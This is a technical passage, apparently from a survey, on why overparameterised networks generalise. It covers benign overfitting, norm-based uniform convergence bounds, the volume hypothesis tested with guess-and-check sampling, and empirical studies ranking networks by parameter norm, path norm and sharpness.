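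Suppose 10 signal coordinates have variance 1, 10 million "junk" coordinates have a total variance of 100, and there are 10,000 training examples. Then k* is 10 and R_k* is 10 million, so the noise adds 0.001σ² + 0.001σ², up to constants. Each training input has its own junk vector, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The fit reproduces the noise in that example's label by adding a small multiple of its junk vector to the weights. A new input's junk vector is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so the stored noise has almost no effect on its prediction.

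The model must also recover the rule, which requires the total variance to be small compared with n times the largest variance. When all directions have the same variance, as in Bach's example with 100 training examples, adding dimensions makes the noise harmless but also stops the model from recovering the rule. Benign overfitting therefore needs a few high-variance directions for the signal and very many low-variance ones for the noise.

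This condition is narrow when the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many dimensions. Variances like 1/k^1.01 fall too fast, and variances like 1/k fall too slowly because their sum is infinite. Variances like 1/(k·ln²k) are benign. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. Adding a small amount of noise of equal variance to every input coordinate is then enough, even if the original variances fall very quickly.

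### Why the norm grows when the fit is good

Fitting the label noise requires larger weights. If the junk part of each input has squared length λ, fitting an error e in one label means adding e/λ times that junk vector to the weights, which adds e²/λ to their squared norm. Over n examples the total is about σ²n/λ, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With σ² = 1 and λ = 100, the total is 10 for 1,000 examples and 10,000 for a million.

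Zhou and colleagues studied this problem with an unlimited number of junk coordinates, where the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as regression on the signal alone with an ℓ2 penalty of λ. If λ grows more slowly than n, its test error approaches σ², the lowest possible. They then tried to derive this from uniform convergence:

- Over all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm fit, the largest difference between test and training error grows without limit.
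- Over only the typical outputs of the algorithm, any two-sided bound is at least 3σ², while a proof would need σ².

The second result uses Nagarajan and Kolter's reversal. If there are no signal coordinates, a predictor that fits the data with the junk coordinates reversed outputs −y for every original example. Its squared error on the original data is therefore about (2σ)² = 4σ², but its test error is σ², so the difference is 3σ².

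### Considering only exact fits

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the set to low-norm weight vectors that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the troublesome pairs, in which the predictor does not fit the data. The set now depends on the sample, but learning theorists have used this kind of bound since the early 1980s for problems without label noise.

They proved that, among exact fits with a norm of at most α times the minimum, the worst test error tends to α²σ². A fit with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a limiting error of at most 1.21σ². In this problem, neither a low norm nor an exact fit guarantees good generalisation on its own, but the two together do. This result is the best evidence that the size of the weights, rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution, matters for generalisation.

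Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to any linear regression problem with Gaussian inputs and noise. With high probability, every exact fit with norm at most B has a test error of at most

(1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input, γ vanishes as n grows, and B must be at least the norm of the true rule w*. Putting in the norm of the minimum-norm fit gives nearly

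(σ + ‖w*‖·√(λ/n))²,

where λ is now the total variance of the weak directions. The table uses λ = 100, σ = 1 and ‖w*‖ = 1, leaving out the correction factors. Always predicting zero would give an error of 2.

| Training examples | Bound on the norm of the fit | Bound on its test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 1.02 |

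The norm rises while the test error falls, and the norm-based bound correctly predicts the fall. A growing norm alone is therefore not evidence against the explanation. For the explanation to hold, the norm must grow no faster than the label noise requires.

The result depends on precise constants. According to Zhou and colleagues, an older general theorem implies a bound of the same form, but with an extra factor of 200,000·log³n. With even an extra factor of 2, the bound would no longer show that the error reaches its lowest possible level. The correction factors in Koehler and colleagues' proof also contain constants of up to 66, so at moderate sample sizes the proven bound is looser than the table suggests.

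These results do not give a useful bound for Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. A classifier made only of the noise weights fits every training example but does no better than chance on new ones, and its normalised margin is only about 6% below the trained classifier's. Any bound that covers every exact fit with a margin this close to the trained classifier's must therefore allow an error of 50%. In regression the guarantee weakens gradually as the norm rises above the minimum, but here it is useless by the time the margin has fallen about 6%.

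Koehler and colleagues' theorem also covers the ℓ1 norm, although the number of dimensions must then grow faster than exponentially in n. They expected the ℓ2 version to hold beyond Gaussian inputs but did not prove it. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that results for the minimum ℓ1 norm can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, and finds benign overfitting without the Gaussian assumption for ℓp norms with p above 1. Koehler and colleagues also left open how to apply their approach to deep networks, where the explanation is most needed.

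### Limits on any bound computed from the data

Other results are not stated in terms of uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long proved in 2021 that for minimum-norm regression, no bound that depends only on the learned predictor and the sample size can be tight. Koehler and colleagues reply that their bounds are outside this class. The bounds in the class cannot use the fact that the training error is zero, and they limit the error above the noise level σ² instead of the difference between test and training error.

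*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) covers bounds that can use the whole training set and the learned function. It proves that no such bound is tight for all algorithms and distributions if the set of functions can label d inputs in every possible way and there are at most d/2 training examples. Under these conditions, any estimate of the test error is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in a large share of cases.

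Suppose there are 10,000 images, each with one of two possible labels, and an algorithm trains on 5,000 of them and returns a function h that labels those 5,000 correctly. If h is the true labelling, its error over all 10,000 images is 0%. If the labels of the other 5,000 images are unrelated to h, it gets about half of them wrong, and its error is about 25%. The function and the training data are the same in both cases, so any estimate of h's error computed from them is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

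Bounds based on the norm, the margin or the path norm use only the function and the data, so Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to them. They acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem does not imply that a norm-based bound is loose for any particular network and data set. It covers random labellings, for which no method could predict the unseen labels, and a bound could be loose for those but tight for photographs of cats and ships.

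This theorem does not cover bounds that also use a full description of the training algorithm. But if there is too little data to learn every function in a set, and the algorithm learns some of them well, then no estimate of its test error is accurate for all of them. Gastpar and colleagues work this out for linear functions in modular arithmetic with 11 possible labels. Two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the test error is either 0% or about 91%. For algorithms that favour a fixed subset of these functions, no estimate comes within 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two values.

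As in the two-weight model, several rules fit the training data, and the data are not enough to determine which one is true. One solution is to collect more information. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, moves from uniform convergence to a method that estimates test error from unlabelled data, and reports that the estimates are remarkably precise. However, such an estimate, like a test on held-out examples, measures how well a network generalises but does not explain why.

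Gastpar and colleagues recommend instead that anyone proposing a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. The ℓ2 explanation can meet this recommendation for linear classifiers, because its guarantee assumes that some short weight vector gives every possible input a large margin. For a deep network trained on images, the corresponding assumption would be that some low-norm network fits the true labels with a large margin on both training and new images.

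## The case that gradient descent is not the source of generalisation

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would reach a good solution, and gradient descent would merely be a fast one. This is a stronger claim than that norm-based bounds cannot explain generalisation, because gradient descent might still pick out the good solutions even if those bounds fail.

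An early version of this argument came from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), in which Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. With all 13 methods, the classifier generalised far better than a linear model, and Huang and colleagues attributed this more to the geometry of the loss function than to the optimiser. But methods that improve a network step by step may share a bias, so their similar results do not show that the bias comes from the network.

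### Guess and check

A cleaner test replaces the search with guess and check. This procedure draws all the weights at random, for instance uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly.

Guess and check amounts to sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Because the weights are drawn at random, the prior probability of a function is the share of weight space that computes it. The likelihood is 1 if the function fits the training data and 0 if it does not. After normalising, each fitting function has a posterior probability proportional to its volume in weight space. Guess and check returns functions with these probabilities, so the method's average test error is the average over all the fits.

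Suppose we draw networks at random and keep only those that fit the training examples. One in 1,000 computes the true rule, and the rest label inputs at random, with even odds for each of two labels. With 5 training examples, about one in 32 of the bad networks fits by luck, so only about 3% of the networks we keep compute the true rule. With 10 examples about half of them do, and with 20 examples 99.9% do. Good solutions can therefore fill a small part of the weight space, as long as they fill much more of it than the networks that fit by luck.

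The procedure is extremely slow. A classifier that guesses at random fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 draws and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion, so experiments use at most a few dozen examples.

### Random networks compared with trained ones

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, reported that gradient-free methods reach test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent when training data are scarce. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 training images. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, yet guess and check, one of the gradient-free methods, did much better than linear models.

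Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within the same range of normalised loss, which they computed after dividing each layer's weights by their ℓ2 norm to remove the effect of rescaling. They say stochastic gradient descent would look much better without this grouping, because most random networks that fit the training data have a high normalised loss.

A low normalised loss means large margins relative to the size of the weights, so the experiment is compatible with the first half of the ℓ2 argument, that training raises the normalised margin. It suggests only that gradient descent has little further advantage once the normalised losses match.

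For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random points near the best network found so far. Both searches found networks that generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

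### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent from uniform weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments | 83.6% |
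| Stochastic gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs. Once the network classifies all 16 images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so training nearly stops while the margins are still small. Standard initialisation avoids this by scaling the weights to the size of each layer. The scale does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

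Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data. Test accuracy still improved in almost every case. With so few examples, the solutions that gradient descent finds must therefore occupy a small part of the volume of networks that fit the data.

### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check improves as the network widens, which would explain the success of large networks without appealing to gradient descent. Peleg and Hein traced this finding to the normalisation, which divides a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm grows with its rank even when its spectral norm stays the same, so a narrow and a wide network with the same normalised loss can compute quite different functions.

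They instead divided the output by the steepest slope they measured on the training and test images. For a given normalised loss, guess and check became less accurate as width increased. Since the two normalisations gave opposite results, Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on plain average test accuracy, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

| Change to the network | Stochastic gradient descent | Guess and check | Chance that a random draw fits |
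|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Better | About the same | About the same |
| More depth | The same or worse | Worse | Lower |

Extra width improved generalisation only in networks trained by gradient descent, and the margins of these networks relative to the slope also grew strongly. In random networks these margins grew only slightly. This supports the idea that gradient descent contributes its own bias and that this bias involves margins. Extra depth hurt generalisation with both methods, so Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since all of these comparisons used very small training sets.

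### Why random fits can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises if a narrow "teacher" network exists that labels every input correctly. The network that guess and check draws, the "student", can be much wider. The proof counts the draws:

1. Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check meets such a network after about 1/p draws, and stops there if it has not stopped earlier.
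2. Its answer therefore comes from a list of about 1/p networks, all drawn without looking at the data.
3. A network with test error above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that any bad network on the list fits is at most e^(−εn)/p.
4. This chance becomes small once n is larger than log(1/p)/ε.

The exact condition, for a failure probability of δ, is n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε.

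The probability p is larger than one might expect because many settings of the student's weights compute the teacher's function. Suppose each weight takes one of 16 values, one of which is zero. The teacher has 100 inputs and 5 hidden units, and the student has 1,000 hidden units and 101,000 weights. The student computes the teacher's function if 5 of its units have the teacher's weights and the other 995 have output weights of zero. This fixes 1,500 weights. The other 99,500 can take any value, because they lead into units that do not affect the output.

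So p is at least 16^(−1500), and log(1/p) is at most about 4,160. The theorem then guarantees a test error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, from about 41,700 examples. Counting all the student's weights would raise that to 2.8 million. The student's size still matters, but much less than its number of weights suggests.

The theorem also implies that in this case, with 50,000 training examples, all but a vanishingly small fraction of the fits, by volume, have a test error below 10%. Buzaglo and colleagues conclude that a training method can generalise badly only if it strongly favours the fits in that fraction.

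It is unknown whether real tasks have a narrow teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of standard networks on ImageNet. To match a ResNet-18 with 30% error, each layer of the teacher could have an eighth of the usual channels, for a total of about 241,000 weights. To match a ResNet-50 with 25% error, the teacher could have about 159,000 weights. The researchers could not check whether such networks exist, because ordinary training may fail to find them. No network has zero test error even on MNIST, and the version of the theorem for imperfect teachers needs many more examples when the target error is small.

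Buzaglo and colleagues compared their counting argument with norm-based bounds. If inputs and weights are integers, every correct classification has a margin of at least 1, so an ℓ2 bound applies. The number of examples that bound requires grows exponentially with depth. The counting argument avoids this growth, but the number of examples it requires depends mildly on width.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

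With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher occupy no volume, just as a single point on a line has no length. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore allow each copied weight to vary slightly. This works if the teacher's output is not too sensitive to small changes. They give each surplus ReLU unit a negative bias that keeps it switched off, so the weights leaving it can take any value. In a student of width 100 that copies a teacher of width 5, about 95% of the weights between hidden layers are free.

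For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, they prove that a uniformly random fit errs on a share of inputs of order

w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. An error here means a prediction that misses the true value by more than a small tolerance. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 15,000, while the student has roughly 100,000 weights. Madhow and Wang call uniform sampling the "dumbest possible" learning rule. They chose it to isolate the contribution of the architecture, and they name its lack of realism as the main limitation of their work.

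The theorem also allows an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order W·ε, where W is the network's width. Ignoring constants, this is 500% for a network of width 100 with 5% wrong labels, so at that width the bound is informative only if less than about 1% of the labels are wrong. The theorem still shows that a random network that fits a few wrong labels can generalise.

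### Matrix factorisation separates width from depth

Alexander and colleagues proved in 2025 that the volume hypothesis fails for some networks and holds for others. In matrix factorisation, generalisation under guess and check falls to chance as the width grows and becomes perfect as the depth grows. Gradient descent, which favours low-rank solutions when it starts from small weights, generalises well throughout.

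The effect of width is easiest to see when the data are some of the matrix's entries. With two layers and H hidden units, each entry of the product is a sum of H random terms. As H grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent normal variables, so the known entries carry less and less information about the missing ones. When H is large, guess and check matches the known entries but fills in the rest with noise.

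This theorem assumes an anti-symmetric activation, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or no activation. ReLU is not anti-symmetric. Its outputs are never negative, so entries in the same row of the product stay correlated however wide the network is.

The theorem for depth assumes no activation function, normally distributed weights and a normalised product. When we multiply many random matrices, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others. For 2×2 matrices with standard normal entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller doubles on average with each layer, so it is typically roughly a thousand after ten layers. Random deep products are therefore close to rank one, which is the right bias if the true matrix has rank one.

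The result for width does not contradict Buzaglo and colleagues. The number of examples they require rises with the student's width, so their result does not cover unlimited width with a fixed amount of data. In the example above, a student with 100,000 hidden units instead of 1,000 would need 2.8 million examples instead of 41,700. The benefit of depth, however, is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured in ReLU networks on images. A preference for rank one helps to recover a low-rank matrix, but it may not help to distinguish birds from ships.

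Buzaglo and colleagues found a similar effect of depth in diagonal linear networks with normally distributed weights, when only one coefficient of the true rule was non-zero. Random fits with two or three layers were hardly better than those with one, while much deeper networks did significantly better. Gradient flow from tiny weights already favours sparse solutions in two-layer networks, so at that depth it has a bias that random sampling of fits lacks.

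### What untrained networks compute

If volume explains generalisation, networks with random weights should tend to compute functions like those that real tasks require. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this without training data. They drew random weights and evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of the resulting function by its share of high frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well a standard compression algorithm shrinks its outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

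Practically all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws almost never produce. Other design choices changed the preference:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations, residual (skip) connections, layer normalisation | Lower |
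| Width, size of the bias terms | None |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, multiplication of internal signals | Higher |
| Larger weights, greater depth | Higher, though not in plain ReLU networks |

Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no universal bias towards simplicity. Each architecture is biased towards its own level of complexity, which is low for popular designs. They built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone is not enough to produce generalisation.

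A preference for simplicity helps only when the task is simple in the same sense. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of a network with random weights correlates strongly with that of the trained network, and that architectures favouring complex functions can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Gradient descent can still reach functions that random draws of the weights would almost never produce, so the initial preference is strong but not decisive.

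The complexity of random ReLU networks does not depend on the size of their weights, and this is the finding that fits the ℓ2 norm explanation least well. In tanh networks, by contrast, small weights do give simpler functions, much as in Bartlett's sigmoid networks.

### Larger training sets

We may learn little about ordinary training from the experiments on a few dozen images. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the studies for and against the hypothesis used data sets of different sizes. Networks found by drawing random weights until one fit the data had generalised poorly, while volume estimates made with methods from molecular simulation had supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues examined sizes in between, using networks with binary weights and a sampling algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

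Across several architectures and data sets, the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This agrees with the counting argument, in which each new example removes a share of the bad fits. Peleg and Hein's gap of about 13 percentage points, measured with 16 images, therefore probably overstates what gradient descent contributes on larger data sets. However, binary networks are a special case, and the advantage can shrink without disappearing.

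Direct measurements of volume are also mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that "poisoned" minima, which fit the training data but generalise poorly, had significantly smaller volumes than the minima that ordinary training finds, as the hypothesis predicts. But minima found with little data could be larger than those found with more data, even though the latter generalise better. Volume can therefore indicate generalisation only when the solutions being compared fit the same data.

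### What would remain of the ℓ2 explanation

If the volume hypothesis held for large networks, bounds based on norms or margins could still explain why the typical fit predicts well, because they apply to a function no matter how it was found. But fits with a small function norm or a large normalised margin would be common because of the architecture, and gradient descent would find them for the same reason that random draws do.

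The parameter norm cannot explain why some randomly sampled networks generalise and others do not. If we draw 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1, ‖θ‖ is about 57.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Nearly all such networks therefore have almost the same norm, whether or not they generalise. They can still differ in the margin they achieve with weights of that size.

Margins seem to matter among random networks. Chiang and colleagues found that, among guess-and-check networks that classified every training example correctly, those with a lower normalised loss had better test accuracy. Guess-and-check uses no gradients, so the link between margin and test accuracy does not depend on gradient descent. However, Peleg and Hein found that as networks widened, a given loss went with better or worse accuracy depending on the normalisation. For random fits, the evidence that margins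 track generalisation is therefore much stronger within one architecture than between architectures.

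## Does the norm of a trained network predict its test error?

If small weights explain generalisation, then among networks that fit the same training data, those with smaller norms should have smaller generalisation gaps. Researchers have tested this by training thousands of networks and measuring the norm and the gap of each. The plain parameter norm predicts the gap poorly, although some closely related quantities predict it better.

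### How to rank networks by a measure

Norm-based bounds for deep networks are far too large to compare directly with the true test error, so ranking studies test whether the bounds still rank networks correctly by test error.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures on them. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, with three options for each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks.

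They trained the networks to a training loss of 0.01 and discarded the few that did not reach it. A shared stopping point matters because weights keep growing after a network fits its data, as they did in the network Soudry and colleagues trained. If networks stop at different losses, a measure may only reflect how long each one trained.

The comparison is also fair to the ℓ2 explanation because the networks have the same loss. Their margins are therefore roughly the same, so among networks of the same depth, a larger parameter norm means a smaller normalised margin.

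Jiang and colleagues compared the two rankings pair by pair. A pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The average over all pairs is Kendall's rank correlation. A value of 0.4 means that the measure orders about 70% of pairs correctly.

This score can mislead when one choice dominates. In these experiments, a measure that captured only a network's depth would score 0.36, although it could not distinguish two networks of the same depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score. They varied one choice at a time with the other six fixed, computed the correlation within each group of three networks, and averaged over groups and then over the seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this second score.

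### Path norm, sharpness and the balanced norm

The path norm does not change when units are rescaled. To define it, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and take the ℓ2 norm of these products. We can compute it by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, summing the outputs and taking the square root.

Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves these products unchanged, so the unit with weights 4 and 1 from the earlier example and its rescaled version with weights 2 and 2 both have a path norm of 4.

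Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights worsen the fit. In the work on large step sizes, it refers to the curvature of the loss. For the version that did best in this study, Jiang and colleagues changed the weights in the most damaging direction they could find, limiting the change to each weight in proportion to its size. The measure is the inverse of the largest limit at which the training error stayed at or below 10%, so a network is sharp if tiny changes are enough to push its error past that threshold.

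They also computed a balanced version of the parameter norm by rescaling the layers to have equal Frobenius norms and adding up the squares of those norms. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the result is the smallest ‖θ‖² that any rescaling of whole layers can give.

The table shows how each measure correlates with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10. A good measure of complexity should correlate positively in every column.

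| Measure | All pairs | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.83 | −0.72 | −0.67 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Balanced parameter norm | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
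| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The parameter norm orders about 54% of pairs correctly, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The path norm orders 69% correctly and the best sharpness measure 74%. To show how good a score can be, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Averaged over the seven choices, this noisy ranking scores 0.49 and the sharpness measure 0.52.

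The spectral-norm bound orders only 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ordering would be more accurate. The bare product of the layers' spectral norms does slightly worse, with a rank correlation of −0.56. This is mainly because deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in this experiment, while the product grows with depth as it gains factors.

The balanced norm is the study's best evidence for the ℓ2 explanation, because it is an ℓ2 norm of the weights with one source of arbitrariness removed. Part of its success comes from depth, but its average correlation over the other six choices is still 0.29, compared with 0.01 for the plain parameter norm, 0.21 for the path norm and 0.46 for sharpness.

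The plain norm probably does so much worse because all these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Gradient flow keeps the layers of a homogeneous network balanced, but not necessarily those of a network with batch normalisation. Jiang and colleagues merged the normalisation into the weights before measuring them, after which a few layers can dominate the norm.

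The balanced norm still fails for dropout and width, and it does worse than sharpness. The success of sharpness does not seem to depend on the norm. One bound that divides the parameter norm by the size of the change that the weights can tolerate has an overall correlation of 0.400, compared with 0.399 without the norm.

The seven choices could affect both the gap and the measure without any direct link between the two. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by calculating how much information a measure gives about the gap when up to two of the choices are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the parameter norm scores 0.004, the path norm 0.024 and the best sharpness measure 0.054. Random numbers score 0.0001, and the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points scores 0.050. The spectral-norm bound scores 0.036, because a strong correlation in either direction raises the score.

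Repeating the main experiment five times barely changed the results. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the parameter norm did better, with an overall correlation of 0.37, but most of that came from depth. The average correlation over the seven choices was only 0.12. The study covers only fairly small convolutional networks, trained on two image data sets without data augmentation.

### Why dropout raises the norm and narrows the gap

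Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. In these experiments, more dropout almost always meant a smaller generalisation gap but also larger weights. The parameter norm, the distance from the starting weights and the spectral-norm bound all have strongly negative correlations in the dropout column.

Jiang and colleagues call this unexpected, because a larger norm should mean a greater capacity to overfit. They conclude that regularising a network by adding randomness to its training can increase its norm, but they do not establish how.

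One mechanism their data suggest is that more dropout lengthens training, which gives the weights more time to move away from their starting values. Within the dropout comparisons, the number of steps needed to bring the training loss down to 0.1 has a correlation of −0.86 with the generalisation gap. Since more dropout narrows the gap, networks with more dropout must have needed more steps.

Dropout also raises the loss for any given weights. Suppose a correct score of 4 is the sum of two units' contributions of 2 each. Dropout removes each unit half the time and doubles the contributions of the remaining units. The score is then 8 in a quarter of cases, 4 in half and 0 in a quarter. The average logistic loss is about 0.18, compared with 0.018 for a steady score of 4. The gradient therefore keeps increasing the weights long after it would have become small without dropout.

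It is less clear whether the path norm correctly predicts the effect of dropout on generalisation, because Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 for dropout in their main results and −0.19 in their full list.

The dropout result shows that networks can generalise better while their norms grow, so something other than the norm must account for the improvement. Low-norm solutions may still generalise. One could restrict the ℓ2 explanation to training without added randomness, but batch size also controls randomness, and when it varies, the parameter norm is related to generalisation in the direction the explanation predicts, with a correlation of 0.24.

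### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging a measure by its average performance. If a theory predicts the effect of the learning rate correctly but the effect of depth wrongly, the average hides its failure on depth.

They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, the number of training examples, or the data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gives 100 comparisons per pair of settings, and ignored differences in the generalisation gap that were too small to separate from noise. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. A measure's robust error is its error on the worst pair.

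They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons, and none had a lower robust error than a coin flip. Every measure was wrong every time on at least one pair of settings. A measure fails this test if it does badly on just one pair among thousands, so they also looked at each kind of change separately.

| What changes | How the measures did |
|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Most predicted the change correctly, but some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks |
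| Learning rate | Norm-based measures did better than the others |
| Depth | Every measure failed completely on some pairs, and many failed on most |
| Width | Every measure had a robust error close to 100% |

The result for width is weaker than it looks. All the networks were heavily overparameterised, so width barely changed the generalisation gap and there was little change for a measure to predict. Of 4,000 pairs of networks that differed in width, only 328 remained after the noise filter. Studies that do not filter out noise may be scoring their measures partly on chance.

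A few PAC-Bayes measures did well on some pairs of depths, such as three and four layers, and their failures came almost entirely from CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues, however, found several measures that handled depth well on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, while none in the later one did. Both found that the path norm does well on average and that products of spectral norms do badly.

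Dziugaite and colleagues also use the support vector machine to question what a correlation between the norm and test error would mean. A linear classifier trained this way has a guarantee on its test error that depends on the norm of its weight vector. If we halve the weights after training, the predictions and test error stay the same, but the norm halves and the guarantee no longer holds. They conclude that the norm results from the interaction between the data and the training method. Data that are hard to separate lead to both large norms and high error, so the two are correlated even though the norm doesn't cause the error.

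This is compatible with the two-step argument, in which the norm only has to be evidence that the solution lies in a simple set. But it limits how far the explanation extends to new settings, since the link between norm and test error can break whenever the training method changes.

### Norms grow with the training set

A bound on test error should fall about as fast as the error itself as training data is added. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

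| Quantity | Growth with the number of examples n | Effect of 16 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from starting weights | At least n^0.4 | 3.0 times larger |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | About n | 16 times larger |
| Spectral-norm bounds on test error | At least n^0.68 | 6.6 times larger |
| Actual test error | n^(−0.43) | 3.3 times smaller |

The norms in the numerator of these bounds grow faster than the √n in the denominator, so the bounds increase with n. A bound based only on the number of weights would at least fall as n grows, so replacing the number of weights with norms has made the dependence on n worse.

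A growing norm is not always a problem. In noisy linear regression, the bound of Koehler and colleagues falls even as the norm grows. For these networks, however, the bounds grow too, and MNIST has little label noise.

Nagarajan and Kolter varied the setting to see how general the problem was. With widths of 128 and 2,000, the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.94 and n^0.79, respectively. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds fell only like n^(−0.07), while the test error fell like n^(−0.35). When they used the median margin instead of the margin that 99% of the examples reach, the bounds still grew like n^0.48.

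The growth also occurs with the squared loss, not only with logistic-type losses, which drive the weights towards infinity. With the squared loss, the distance from the starting weights grew like n^0.35. In a network of width 256, the parameter norm grew at least as fast as n^0.42 once there were more than about 8,000 examples.

Batch size affects the bounds most. With 32 examples per step instead of one, the bounds fell as the training set size n grew, but only like n^(−0.23), while the test error fell like n^(−0.44). With n fixed at 16,384, increasing the batch size shrank the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly.

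Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the weights that has little effect on predictions. Two further measurements support this. First, they trained twice from the same initial weights on the same examples in different orders. The distance between the two solutions grew with n about as fast as their distance from the initial weights. Second, they trained on two different samples of data. Every network on the straight line between the two solutions had the same test error as the solutions themselves.

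Much of the distance that the weights travel during training makes no difference to the test error, so a bound that increases with the whole distance can grow while the test error stays the same. A better measure would ignore that part of the movement. Sharpness comes closer to doing so, because it depends on how much a change in the weights affects the fit.

### Measuring from the starting weights

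One way to fix the measure is to use the distance the weights move during training instead of their norm. Standard initialisation gives each of the h² weights in a square layer of width h a variance of about 1/h, so the layer's Frobenius norm before training is about √h, or 32 for a width of 1,024 and 64 for a width of 4,096. A bound based on the parameter norm therefore grows with width even for an untrained network, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter report that the distance from the starting weights does not grow with width.

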